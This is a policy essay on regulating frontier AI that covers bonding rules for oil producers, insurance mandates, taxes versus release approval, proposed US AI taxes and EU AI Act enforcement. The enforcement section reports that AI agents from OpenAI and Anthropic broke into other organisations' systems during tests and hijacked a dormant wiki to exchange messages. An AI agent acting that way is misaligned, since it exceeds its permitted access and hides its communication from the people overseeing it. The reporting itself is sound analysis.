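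*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) meas(s the rule's effects by comparing firms that came under it at different times. Every producer had to renew its licence once a year, in a month assigned by the state regulator, and the rule applied to each firm from its first renewal after the start of March 2002. For a year, firms that had posted bonds operated alongside firms that had not, and both faced the same oil price. Firms could not choose their month, and those with different months had similar output and numbers of leases, so a difference between the groups probably came from the rule.

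Many of the smallest producers left the industry. Boomhower's online appendix gives these annual exit rates for firms that were already producing before 1997, with each year running from March to February:

| Size of firm | 2001, before the rule | 2002, as it took effect | 2003, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
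| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Exit by the largest firms barely changed, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts.

Among the smallest 80% of firms, output fell by about 5% when they came under the rule. Boomhower found no measurable drop when firms renewed their licences in other years. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. In the year the rule took effect, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest 60% of firms changed hands, compared with 9% in neighbouring years. Among their most productive leases, the share changing hands rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. The production that disappeared was expensive and, in Boomhower's view, may have cost society more than it was worth.

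Environmental results improved afterwards. Departing firms left about three orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules per lease fell by about a quarter, and by a third among the smallest 80% of firms. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The evidence on exit and orphan wells is stronger than the evidence on violations and blowouts. Boomhower measured changes in violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any firm needed cover. Producers may well have prepared early, but using that date loses the advantage of the staggered renewals. He also could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms. When he compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, which had not adopted the rule, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51% and the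 result for orphan wells hardly changed. Texas made few other changes to its oil and gas rules in those years, and almost all were procedural.

The rule made some firms more careful, but it also worked by pushing out the firms with the worst records. An industry with thousands of producers can improve this way because others can take over a failed firm's wells. This would be much harder in frontier AI, where a handful of companies do most of the work.

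Later research suggests that the problem can return when firms can sell risky assets. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, tracked hundreds of thousands of well transfers across the United States from 1992 to 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. Transferred wells later produced about as much as others, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. Unless the bond covers the whole cleanup bill, an owner has a reason to sell to a buyer that can go bankrupt. AI developers benefit in a similar way when they pass liability to small deployers by contract, and an insurance rule for AI would have to cover those arrangements.

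### When insurers would make AI developers safer

Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance improves safety only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. (He works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but has an obvious interest in the answer.)

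An insurer can charge riskier clients more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect their work, or refuse to cover them. It can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter regulation. But critics have found insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged clients to comply only superficially and hide information.

Trout expects insurance to help least where other pressures already encourage safety. If a chatbot harms its users, the developer may lose customers as well as lawsuits, and it can usually pay the damages. Insurance would correct little in such cases and may weaken the developer's motive to be careful. He sees the most potential for insurance against catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the product. Frontier developers compete for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and each pays for safety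 research that also helps its rivals. A disaster at one company would damage every developer's reputation, but that company would bear only part of the loss.

Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate that would require developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude, ideally through a single specialised insurer. With all the major developers as clients, this insurer would not need to cut prices to win business, and it would recover more of the value of its safety research. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it covers, so that each developer helps pay for the others' accidents and has a reason to watch them. He would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover, because such a company would in effect be insuring itself. He considers a broad mandate with shallow cover worse, and he doubts that the specialised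 insurer would appear without government action.

A mutual might still be too lenient. Its members would want low premiums, and if they were all in a hurry to release new models, they might agree on weak conditions. They would also have to let an insurer owned by their rivals inspect unreleased systems. In Texas, an insurer could refuse a small driller without much effect on anyone else, but refusing a frontier developer would close down a large company's main business, so the insurer would be under great pressure to cover it.

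Texas insurers also had years of records on wells and violations. Nobody has comparable records on AI catastrophes, so an insurer would face the same range of guesses as Weil's jury and have to set a premium before anything had gone wrong.

Insurance can also leave developers with too little reason to take precautions when the possible harm exceeds what they and their insurers can pay. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and $10 billion of insurance, and its system has a 0.2% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that removed this risk would save society $2 billion on average, but it would save the developer and its insurer only $60 million, because together they have only $30 billion to lose. If the precaution costs $100 million, the developer will not want to take it and the insurer has no financial reason to insist, even if both know the odds exactly. More insurance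 would narrow the gap, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that insurers usually demand a limit on their payouts, and they may refuse to cover risks this large and uncertain.

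## Taxing AI or approving its release

Courts and insurers can't collect more than a developer and its insurer own. A government can get around this problem by taxing the risk before any harm occurs or by deciding which systems may go on sale. Economists have compared taxes with direct limits since the 1970s, at first for pollution and more recently for AI.

### Weitzman on prices and quantities

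In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman considered a regulator who does not know what it costs a firm to reduce harm. The regulator can set a price, such as a tax on each tonne of pollution, or a quantity, such as a maximum number of tonnes. If it knew the firm's costs, both would give the same result, because it could pick the tax that led to the right quantity. If it does not know them, a limit makes the firm cut the same amount however expensive the cuts are, while a tax leaves the amount of pollution uncertain.

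Suppose the 50th tonne of cuts costs a factory either $40 or $60, with equal odds, and only the factory knows which. Each further tonne costs $1 more than the last. The 50th tonne is worth $50 to the people downstream, so a cut of about 50 tonnes looks right. The regulator can order exactly that or charge $50 for every tonne the factory still emits. Under the charge, the factory cuts 60 tonnes if its costs are low and 40 if they are high. The better policy depends on how quickly the value of further cuts falls:

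| Fall in value with each further tonne cut | Best cut if costs are low or high | Average loss from the 50-tonne order | Average loss from the $50 charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 52 or 48 tonnes | $10 | $160 |
| $0.25 | 58 or 42 tonnes | $40 | $2.50 |

In the first row, a few tonnes make a big difference, as when a river can absorb some waste but slightly more would kill the fish. Under the charge, the cut varies by 20 tonnes when it should hardly vary. In the second row, every tonne does about the same harm, so the factory should cut much more when cutting is cheap, and the charge gives it a reason to. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the rule that limits are better when the cost of one more unit changes more slowly than its benefit, because a small error in the price then causes a large error in the quantity.

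Weitzman's comparison of taxes and limits favours limits on AI wherever slightly wider access could turn a tolerable risk into a disaster. But his regulator is unsure about the firm's costs. Uncertainty about the harm affects a tax and a limit equally, unless it is correlated with those costs, so his comparison can't settle which is better for a technology whose harm is the main unknown. Guerreiro and his co-authors study a regulator who doesn't know what the developer believes about the harm.

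### A developer who is more optimistic than society

In the model, a single developer can sell an AI system in two periods, the short run and the long run. Each sale benefits the buyer but harms everyone else, for instance by making fraud easier. The developer charges buyers all that the system is worth to them, so it collects the whole benefit, but it suffers only as much harm as any one household. Without regulation, it sells some systems that do more harm than good.

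Nobody knows in advance how harmful the system is. In the first period, the developer can sell it to a limited number of users as a trial, which may reveal something about the harm. A larger trial is more likely to do so but exposes more people to any harm. In the second period, the developer either sells the system to everyone or withdraws it. The developer expects less harm than society does, and neither changes its mind on hearing the other's opinion.

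This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model by leaving out the developer's own small share of the harm and assuming that an informative trial reveals the harm exactly. Selling to everyone earns 100 per period. The system is either harmless or does 700 of harm per period if everyone uses it. The regulator and the public think there is a 50% chance that it is harmful, while the developer thinks the chance is 10%. The chance that a trial reveals the truth is 10% if it covers 1% of users, 20% if it covers 4%, and 50% if it covers 25%.

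The regulator estimates that releasing the system to everyone immediately would lose 250 in the first period, since the expected harm is 350. A trial on 1% of users would lose only 2.5. The trial has a one in ten chance of revealing whether the system is harmful, and there is an even chance that it is harmless and worth 100 in the second period. The expected second-period gain from the trial is therefore 5, which leaves a net gain of 2.5, the most that any trial can achieve.

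| Rule | Users in the first period | Release in the second period | Net benefit over both periods, by the regulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Everyone | Always | −500 |
| Tax on realised damage | Everyone | Only if harmless | −200 |
| Tax on expected damage | 3.24% | Only if the trial shows it is harmless | +0.9 |
| Two-stage approval | 1% | Only if the trial shows it is harmless | +2.5 |

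A tax on realised damage charges the developer for whatever harm occurs, so it works much like strict liability. If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk, and the developer could always pay, the tax would lead to the best outcome. But this developer expects to pay only 70, less than the 100 it earns, so it releases to everyone at once. If the harm appears, the developer withdraws the system, but only after the public has suffered the harm for a whole period. A developer certain that its system was harmless would ignore the tax.

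A tax on expected damage avoids this problem because the regulator sets it in advance from its own estimate. The tax on releasing to everyone is 350, so the developer runs a trial instead. But the developer still expects a good result. It sees a 90% chance of earning 100, so it values an informative result at 90, while the regulator values it at 50. The developer therefore runs a trial more than three times as large as the best one.

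The regulator could add a surcharge for optimistic developers. If it knew a developer's estimate, it could lead the developer to choose the right trial size with a surcharge that is 4 for a 1% trial and rises with the chance that the trial reveals the truth. However, developers could avoid the surcharge by pretending to share the regulator's fears. If the regulator cannot tell what developers believe, it has to set one tax rate for all of them. The most optimistic then run trials that are too large, and the least optimistic run trials that are too small.

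Two-stage approval doesn't require the regulator to know the developer's beliefs. In the first stage, the regulator allows immediate release if the risk is low and otherwise caps the number of users in a trial. In the second stage, it looks at the results and either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. An optimistic developer wants to sell as many copies as the rule allows, so the trial is the right size whatever the developer thinks.

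Approval also works when the developer cannot pay the full tax. Guerreiro and his co-authors model this by assuming that a tax can never exceed the revenue from sales in the same period. A tax on realised damage then fails in both periods. A tax on expected damage still keeps harmful systems off the market in the second period, but it makes trials too large, because the developer no longer pays for all the damage expected from them. In the example, a trial would cost the developer nothing and would include everyone.

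The result supports product-based regulation less than it seems to. In the example, most of the improvement comes from charging before release rather than after, and approval adds only 1.6. In the second period, the best tax on a harmful system takes all its revenue, which amounts to a ban. Guerreiro and colleagues also acknowledge that a more elaborate tax could match approval by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departed from the right trial size. Approval does better because the regulator chooses the trial size and the conditions of release, and a tax that enforced the same choices would do as well.

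### What if the developer is right?

The model evaluates every policy using society's beliefs. That is a reasonable standard for a government, but developers usually know their own systems best, and their optimism could be justified. If the chance of harm in the example really is 10%, a tax on realised damage produces an expected benefit of 120, because the developer releases a system that is probably harmless. Approval produces only about 9, because the regulator requires a small trial and then usually blocks the system for lack of evidence.

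Approval therefore causes a loss of about 111 if the developer is right, and the tax causes a loss of about 203 if the regulator is right. With these numbers, approval is the better choice if the regulator has more than a 35% chance of being right. This comparison uses Shavell's criterion of who knows more about the risk, but also takes into account that the two possible mistakes can cause very different losses. If the possible catastrophe is much larger than the system's value, it could be better to follow the regulator's judgment even if the regulator has a poor record of prediction.

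The model also assumes that a small trial does little harm and that a developer can take a system back. Both assumptions fit the precedents that Guerreiro and his co-authors cite. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new financial products on a limited number of customers under supervision, and more than 50 financial regulators have adopted the approach. Governments have also confined driverless cars to certain areas during pilot programmes. A bad loan product can hurt only the customers in the trial, and a driverless car only the people near it. But one criminal among the first 1% of a powerful AI model's users might cause a disaster, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

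### Why the earlier versions reached a different conclusion

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have rewritten the paper several times, and their policy advice has changed with the assumptions:

| Version | Who decides how novel the design is? | What the trial reveals | Recommended policy | Does it reach the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Developer | The exact harm | Compulsory trial and liability | Nearly |
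| September 2024 | Developer | Part of the truth | Trial and approval | No |
| March 2025 | Nobody; the design already exists | Part of the truth | Trial and approval | Yes |

In the January 2024 revision of their working paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how far its design departs from existing technology. A more novel design is more useful, but its possible harm is more uncertain. They found that approval alone was not enough, because developers still built systems that were too risky.

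Another invented example shows why. A cautious design is worth 60 to users and harms nobody. An ambitious one is worth 100 to users and costs 10 more to develop, but has a 50% chance of causing 80 in harm to other people. On average, the cautious design is worth 60 to society and the ambitious one is worth 50 (100 − 10 − 40). The developer ignores harm to others, so it expects 90 from the ambitious design and builds it. Even if a trial then reveals the harm, the regulator approves the system because its benefit of 100 still exceeds the harm of 80.

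The regulator could prevent this by announcing that it will approve only the cautious design. But once the developer has built the ambitious one, a refusal would throw away a net benefit of at least 20, so the developer has good reason to expect the regulator to give in. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. (A regulator who expects to review many systems might refuse one in order to influence the next, but the model covers only one system.)

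Liability solves the problem in this example. If the developer must pay for the harm, it expects 90 − 40 = 50 from the ambitious design and builds the cautious one. The 80 it might owe is less than the 100 it earns, so it can pay. Compulsory trials make it more likely that a developer can pay, because they reveal the worst systems before the developer has sold them widely. If the harm would exceed the developer's revenue, the developer gains nothing by going ahead and withdraws the system without being ordered to. In January 2024, Guerreiro and his co-authors therefore recommended compulsory trials with liability and saw no need for approval. Their solution delays systems that are safe enough for immediate release, but they thought this loss was small because a trial lasts for only a fraction of a product's life.

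That recommendation relied on the trial revealing the harm exactly. If the trial leaves some doubt, limited liability again encourages developers to gamble. Suppose that after a trial there is still a 20% chance that a system worth 100 will do 700 of harm. The expected harm is 140, so the system should stay off the market. But a developer whose liability is capped at its revenue of 100 expects to pay only 20, so it releases the system.

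In the September 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues allowed for this remaining doubt and for disagreement about the risk. They concluded that taxes were impractical and turned to trials with approval, which they described as second best. The regulator makes the right decision about any system it reviews, but the developer still tends to choose a design that is too novel.

An unregulated developer can also innovate too little. In one numerical example, an unregulated developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6 on an arbitrary scale. A planner acting for society would choose only 0.16 if it had to release the system immediately, but 10.7 if it could run a trial first. With a trial, the planner can choose a much bolder design because it can withdraw the system if the trial goes badly.

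By March 2025, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles had changed their model to begin after the developer had "designed an algorithm". This removed the developer's choice of what to build, which approval could not control, and approval now reached the best outcome. They still reported this result in the abstract of their May 2026 preprint. The conclusion is sound for a system that already exists, but it doesn't refute their earlier finding about what developers choose to build.

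Approval can keep a harmful system off the market, but it gives a developer no reason to choose a design that does less of the harm the regulator would tolerate. To create that reason, the regulator has to charge for the remaining harm. Even then, an overly optimistic developer may not change its design. If it puts the chance of harm from the ambitious design at 10%, it expects to pay only 8, so it still expects 82 after the charge and builds that design. The regulator would then have to charge 40 at the design stage, when it knows least about the system, or restrict the design directly.

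### What the proposed taxes would charge for

The taxes in these models rise with harm, but most of the taxes that American politicians and researchers are proposing rise with something else. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists options for local, state and federal governments in six groups. The aims it gives for these taxes include raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking corporate power, but not making models safer.

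| Group | Number of taxes | What raises the bill | Would a more dangerous model raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Electricity, water, emissions, property or sales | Only if it uses more of them |
| Chips | 2 | Hardware bought or traded | Only if it needs more chips |
| Data | 3 | Data collected or sold | Not directly |
| AI companies and products | 10 | Mostly revenue, use or profit | Only if it sells better |
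| Automation | 4 | Machines replacing workers | Only through its effect on jobs |
| General tax reforms | 5 | Income, consumption or wealth | No |

Some of these are Pigouvian taxes on harms other than accidents and misuse. A tax on a data centre's emissions charges for pollution, and a layoff tax charges for a cost that falls on workers. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP 2026) also separates taxes on AI's specific costs from taxes that share its gains. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are choosing between taxes before deciding what they want to achieve. Their complaint is fair, because a tax that suits one aim can be useless for another. Patel has since assessed the proposals with Aparna Mathur in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026).

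The simplest example is a tax on electricity. A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power would pay about $8.8 million a year. The tax might encourage efficiency and compensate people who live nearby. It would also make training large models slightly more expensive, and the largest models tend to be the most capable. But the charge is the same whether the electricity powers a homework tutor or a model that can break into computer networks, so it gives the owner of the second model no reason to add safeguards.

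The bill that has drawn the most attention would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 6 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044)* (2026). A large AI company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). These rates would increase as unemployment rises above 5%. The money would fund new jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

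If a company's tokens are worth the same as its revenue from them, the revenue tax is the higher of the two. With $10 billion of each, the company would owe $300 million. It would owe the token tax instead only if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which might happen if it gives many of them away. The bill is therefore closer to a revenue tax than its reputation suggests. This is an advantage because it is hard to define what counts as one token, as the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin points out in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Different models divide the same text differently, so a tax on the number of tokens would reward companies for using larger tokens. A tax on value avoids that problem but requires estimating a price for tokens that are not sold.

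Neither version would improve safety much. In the first section's example, the developer earned 100 from an untested release and 70 from a tested one. A 3% revenue tax would narrow that gap by less than 1. If tested systems were exempt, the developer would still keep 97 from the untested release, compared with 70 from the tested one. The tax would have to be more than 30 higher on an untested release to change the decision. A token tax that covered a developer's own use could discourage precautions, since testing a model and having a second model check its answers both use tokens.

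The link to unemployment does address a different uncertainty, about whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly help them. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) finds that this uncertainty makes any fixed policy fragile. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* raises a similar objection to a tax on every unit of computation. A rate that rises with unemployment at least responds to what happens. But a developer whose product helps workers would pay the same rate as one whose product replaces them, so no single developer gains much by building products that help workers.

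Another weakness of profit taxes is that raising the rate would not change what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay now. Ramzanali notes that these companies are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A higher rate would still reduce what they can hope to earn later, as would a promise to share windfall profits.

According to Osmonbekov, Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would instead impose a one-time 50% tax on those three companies and give the public shares in them. The tax doesn't rise with risk, but a public owner might vote differently from a private one because the public also suffers the harm. With the first section's numbers, the public gains nothing from an untested release, because its half of the earnings is 50 and the expected harm is also 50. A tested release brings it 35 in earnings minus 10 in expected harm, or 25. The public's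 representatives would therefore have a reason to vote for testing, if the shares carry votes and the government doesn't come to depend on the income.

Economists who study how to raise revenue efficiently ask for distinctions that have little to do with danger. Korinek, in *Future tax policy*, written with Lee Lockwood, argues that governments should distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as productive capital. Taxing the second can make the whole economy less productive. A safety regulator might worry more about the second, since an AI agent with access to a laboratory or a power grid can do more damage than a chatbot that writes birthday poems. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

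To tax a model according to its risk, a government would have to test the model or trust somebody else's tests. It could use the same results to approve or refuse a release, so a tax would save it little work. The tax could still be useful alongside approval, to charge for the remaining harm from approved systems. The combination would fit Weitzman's rule if regulators refused to approve models whose dangers rise steeply and taxed harms that grow steadily with use.

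Revenue from a cruder tax could pay for the expertise that approval requires. Guerreiro and his co-authors say that governments would need to invest heavily in computing power and skilled staff. The September 2024 version of their paper cites a count in which government institutions had developed only two of 81 large AI models. The sponsors of the current bills have other plans for the money. Salinas suggests spending it on public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste and infrastructure, and the token bill before the U.S. Congress would set up a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor.

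## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, sets conditions that developers must meet when they offer their models in the EU. The EU does not tax AI risk or require approval before a model is released. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to punish developers that do not meet these conditions. The Act has the most detailed enforcement record of any product-based rules for frontier AI, though that record covers only four months.

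### Which models the rules cover

As in EU law on toys, machinery and medical devices, a manufacturer's duties under the Act depend on placing a product on the market. A developer does this when it first supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The rules therefore cover a developer that sells access over the internet and one that lets anyone download a model for free. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market. According to its preamble, it also does not cover a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

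A general-purpose model is one that can perform many tasks and that other firms can build into their products. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would cross this threshold in about 29 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

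Training computation is a convenient trigger because a developer knows the amount before anyone has tested the model. It is only a rough guide to danger, since a more efficient training method can produce the same capability with less computation. But crossing the threshold only requires the developer to examine the model and reduce its risks. Misclassifying a model therefore does less harm than it would under a tax on computation, where the amount used would alone determine what the developer owes.

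### What providers must do

Under the Act, a developer that places a model on the market is its provider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document certain information for the authorities and for the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training material.

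A provider whose model carries systemic risk must also test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks it finds. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The provider must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

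The Act does not define a passing standard for any of these obligations. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, adds some detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is meant only for models with systemic risk. A firm that signs the safety chapter writes a framework that defines levels of risk and states which it will accept. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risk is acceptable. In most cases it must also use outside evaluators.

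Signing is voluntary, but a firm that does not sign has to comply "another way", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Under the code, the developer proposes how much risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can object. This makes the EU's rules less rigid than an ordinary product standard, such as a maximum stopping distance for a car. The rules also cover some of the company's internal procedures, as entity-based regulation does, but the duties apply only if the company has a model that is on the market or being prepared for it.

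### Powers, fines and postponed rules

Before August 2026, the AI Office could not compel anyone to cooperate. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes regulators who depended on developers to volunteer access. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. IAPP reported that Anthropic, meanwhile, was under continued pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos.

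*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the powers the Commission gained on 2 August. The Commission can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint someone else to do so. The provider must give access for the evaluation. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before such an order, it normally holds talks in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and giving a misleading answer or refusing access is enough for a fine. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

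Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, but that the developer does not have to wait for permission to release it.

The fines alone might not deter a large developer. The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, is about 11 days of revenue for a company with steady sales. Suppose that delaying a model for more safety work would cost a developer a tenth of its revenue for as long as the delay lasted. The maximum fine would then equal the cost of a delay of about 110 days. A developer that cared only about the fine would skip any safety work that took longer, even if it was certain to be caught. If it expected to be caught half the time, it would skip anything longer than 55 days. The Act bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, so a company that is growing quickly faces a smaller fine relative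 to its current revenue. A fine of this size could work as a fee, like the parking fines in the first section. The power to withdraw a model from a market of about 450 million people is a much stronger threat.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that firms build on models. The strictest cover "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and education. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that other EU safety rules already cover, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, so it now regulates the companies that make them more closely than many of the companies that adapt them for sensitive uses.

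Some rules on AI systems already apply. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are AI. An EU-wide ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images began on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Enforcement up to December 2026

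On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Cornelißen cites a report that most were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

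By then, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on a different incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. The law requires such reports "without undue delay". The incident happened in the spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the requirement.

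By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September Regnier told reporters the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen says this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called a meeting of the Act's scientific panel on 9 October. Shortly afterwards, at a summit in Dublin, she confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use their models. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

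On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. When the ban on sexual imagery began on 2 December, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta about access to apps for such imagery.

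In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. After four months, these requests were the only known enforcement, and the Commission had not announced a fine, a binding order or a recall under the rules for general-purpose models.

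A case against the two companies would raise a legal problem, because the break-ins happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents it as the first test of how far the Act reaches. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers argue instead that the Act covers only models already on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

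### What has changed at the developers

The best-documented changes are that developers have signed the code, answered the AI Office's questions and filed incident reports. ENISA's tests go further than this paperwork, because they let an outside body look for dangers itself. However, the new powers may not be the reason ENISA has access. Before they took effect, Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered the agency access to an earlier Mythos model.

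It is much harder to show that the Act has made any model less dangerous. None of the coverage of these enforcement steps describes a developer that delayed, altered or withdrew a model because of the Act. A count of incident reports would not settle the matter either, since a rise could mean more accidents or better detection. Companies also cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

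A convincing test would compare how often similar models misbehave under similar conditions before and after the rules, or compare developers subject to the rules with others that are not. The first comparison would need the incident figures that the AI Office was still asking for in November. The second is difficult because every leading developer wants to sell in the EU.

The AI Office is also small for the task. Agence Europe reported before August that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all the new staff work on safety, fewer than 80 people will check more than 30 companies.

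### Can a regulator certify a model with no fixed purpose?

A product standard usually tests whether a product is safe for its intended use. An inspector can check brakes, for example, by measuring how quickly a car stops. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and nobody can test every use. Testing one use also provides little evidence about the safety of another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) point out in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that reasonable worries about a chatbot in medical screening might not apply to similar technology in a word processor.

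The Act's rules for models deal with capabilities that are dangerous whatever the model is sold for. For example, an evaluator can test whether a model can break into computer networks without knowing who its customers will be. The rules for high-risk systems deal with dangers that depend on the use, such as unfair screening of job applicants. This division seems sound, but the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a provider's main duty to the firms that build on its model is to give them information.

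Tests before release can also miss how a model behaves in use, because customers connect it to new tools and find uses that no evaluator thought of. Defenders of the Act can reply that its duties continue after release. Virkkunen told reporters that providers must monitor models that are already on the market, and the incident reports and the power of recall serve the same purpose. Like a limited trial, these measures work only if the first harm is small and the provider can still withdraw the model.

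Imperfect tests may still be worth requiring. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen argued some companies are under competitive pressure and might release products they have not tested enough. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

### Why a weak standard on one firm can reduce safety

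The EU's division also raises the question of which firm should have to meet a safety standard, the one that makes the general model or the one that adapts it. Laufer and colleagues study this with a game between a general developer and a specialist, such as a company that turns the model into a medical assistant. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split the revenue, which depends on the model's final level of safety. Next, the general developer brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further.

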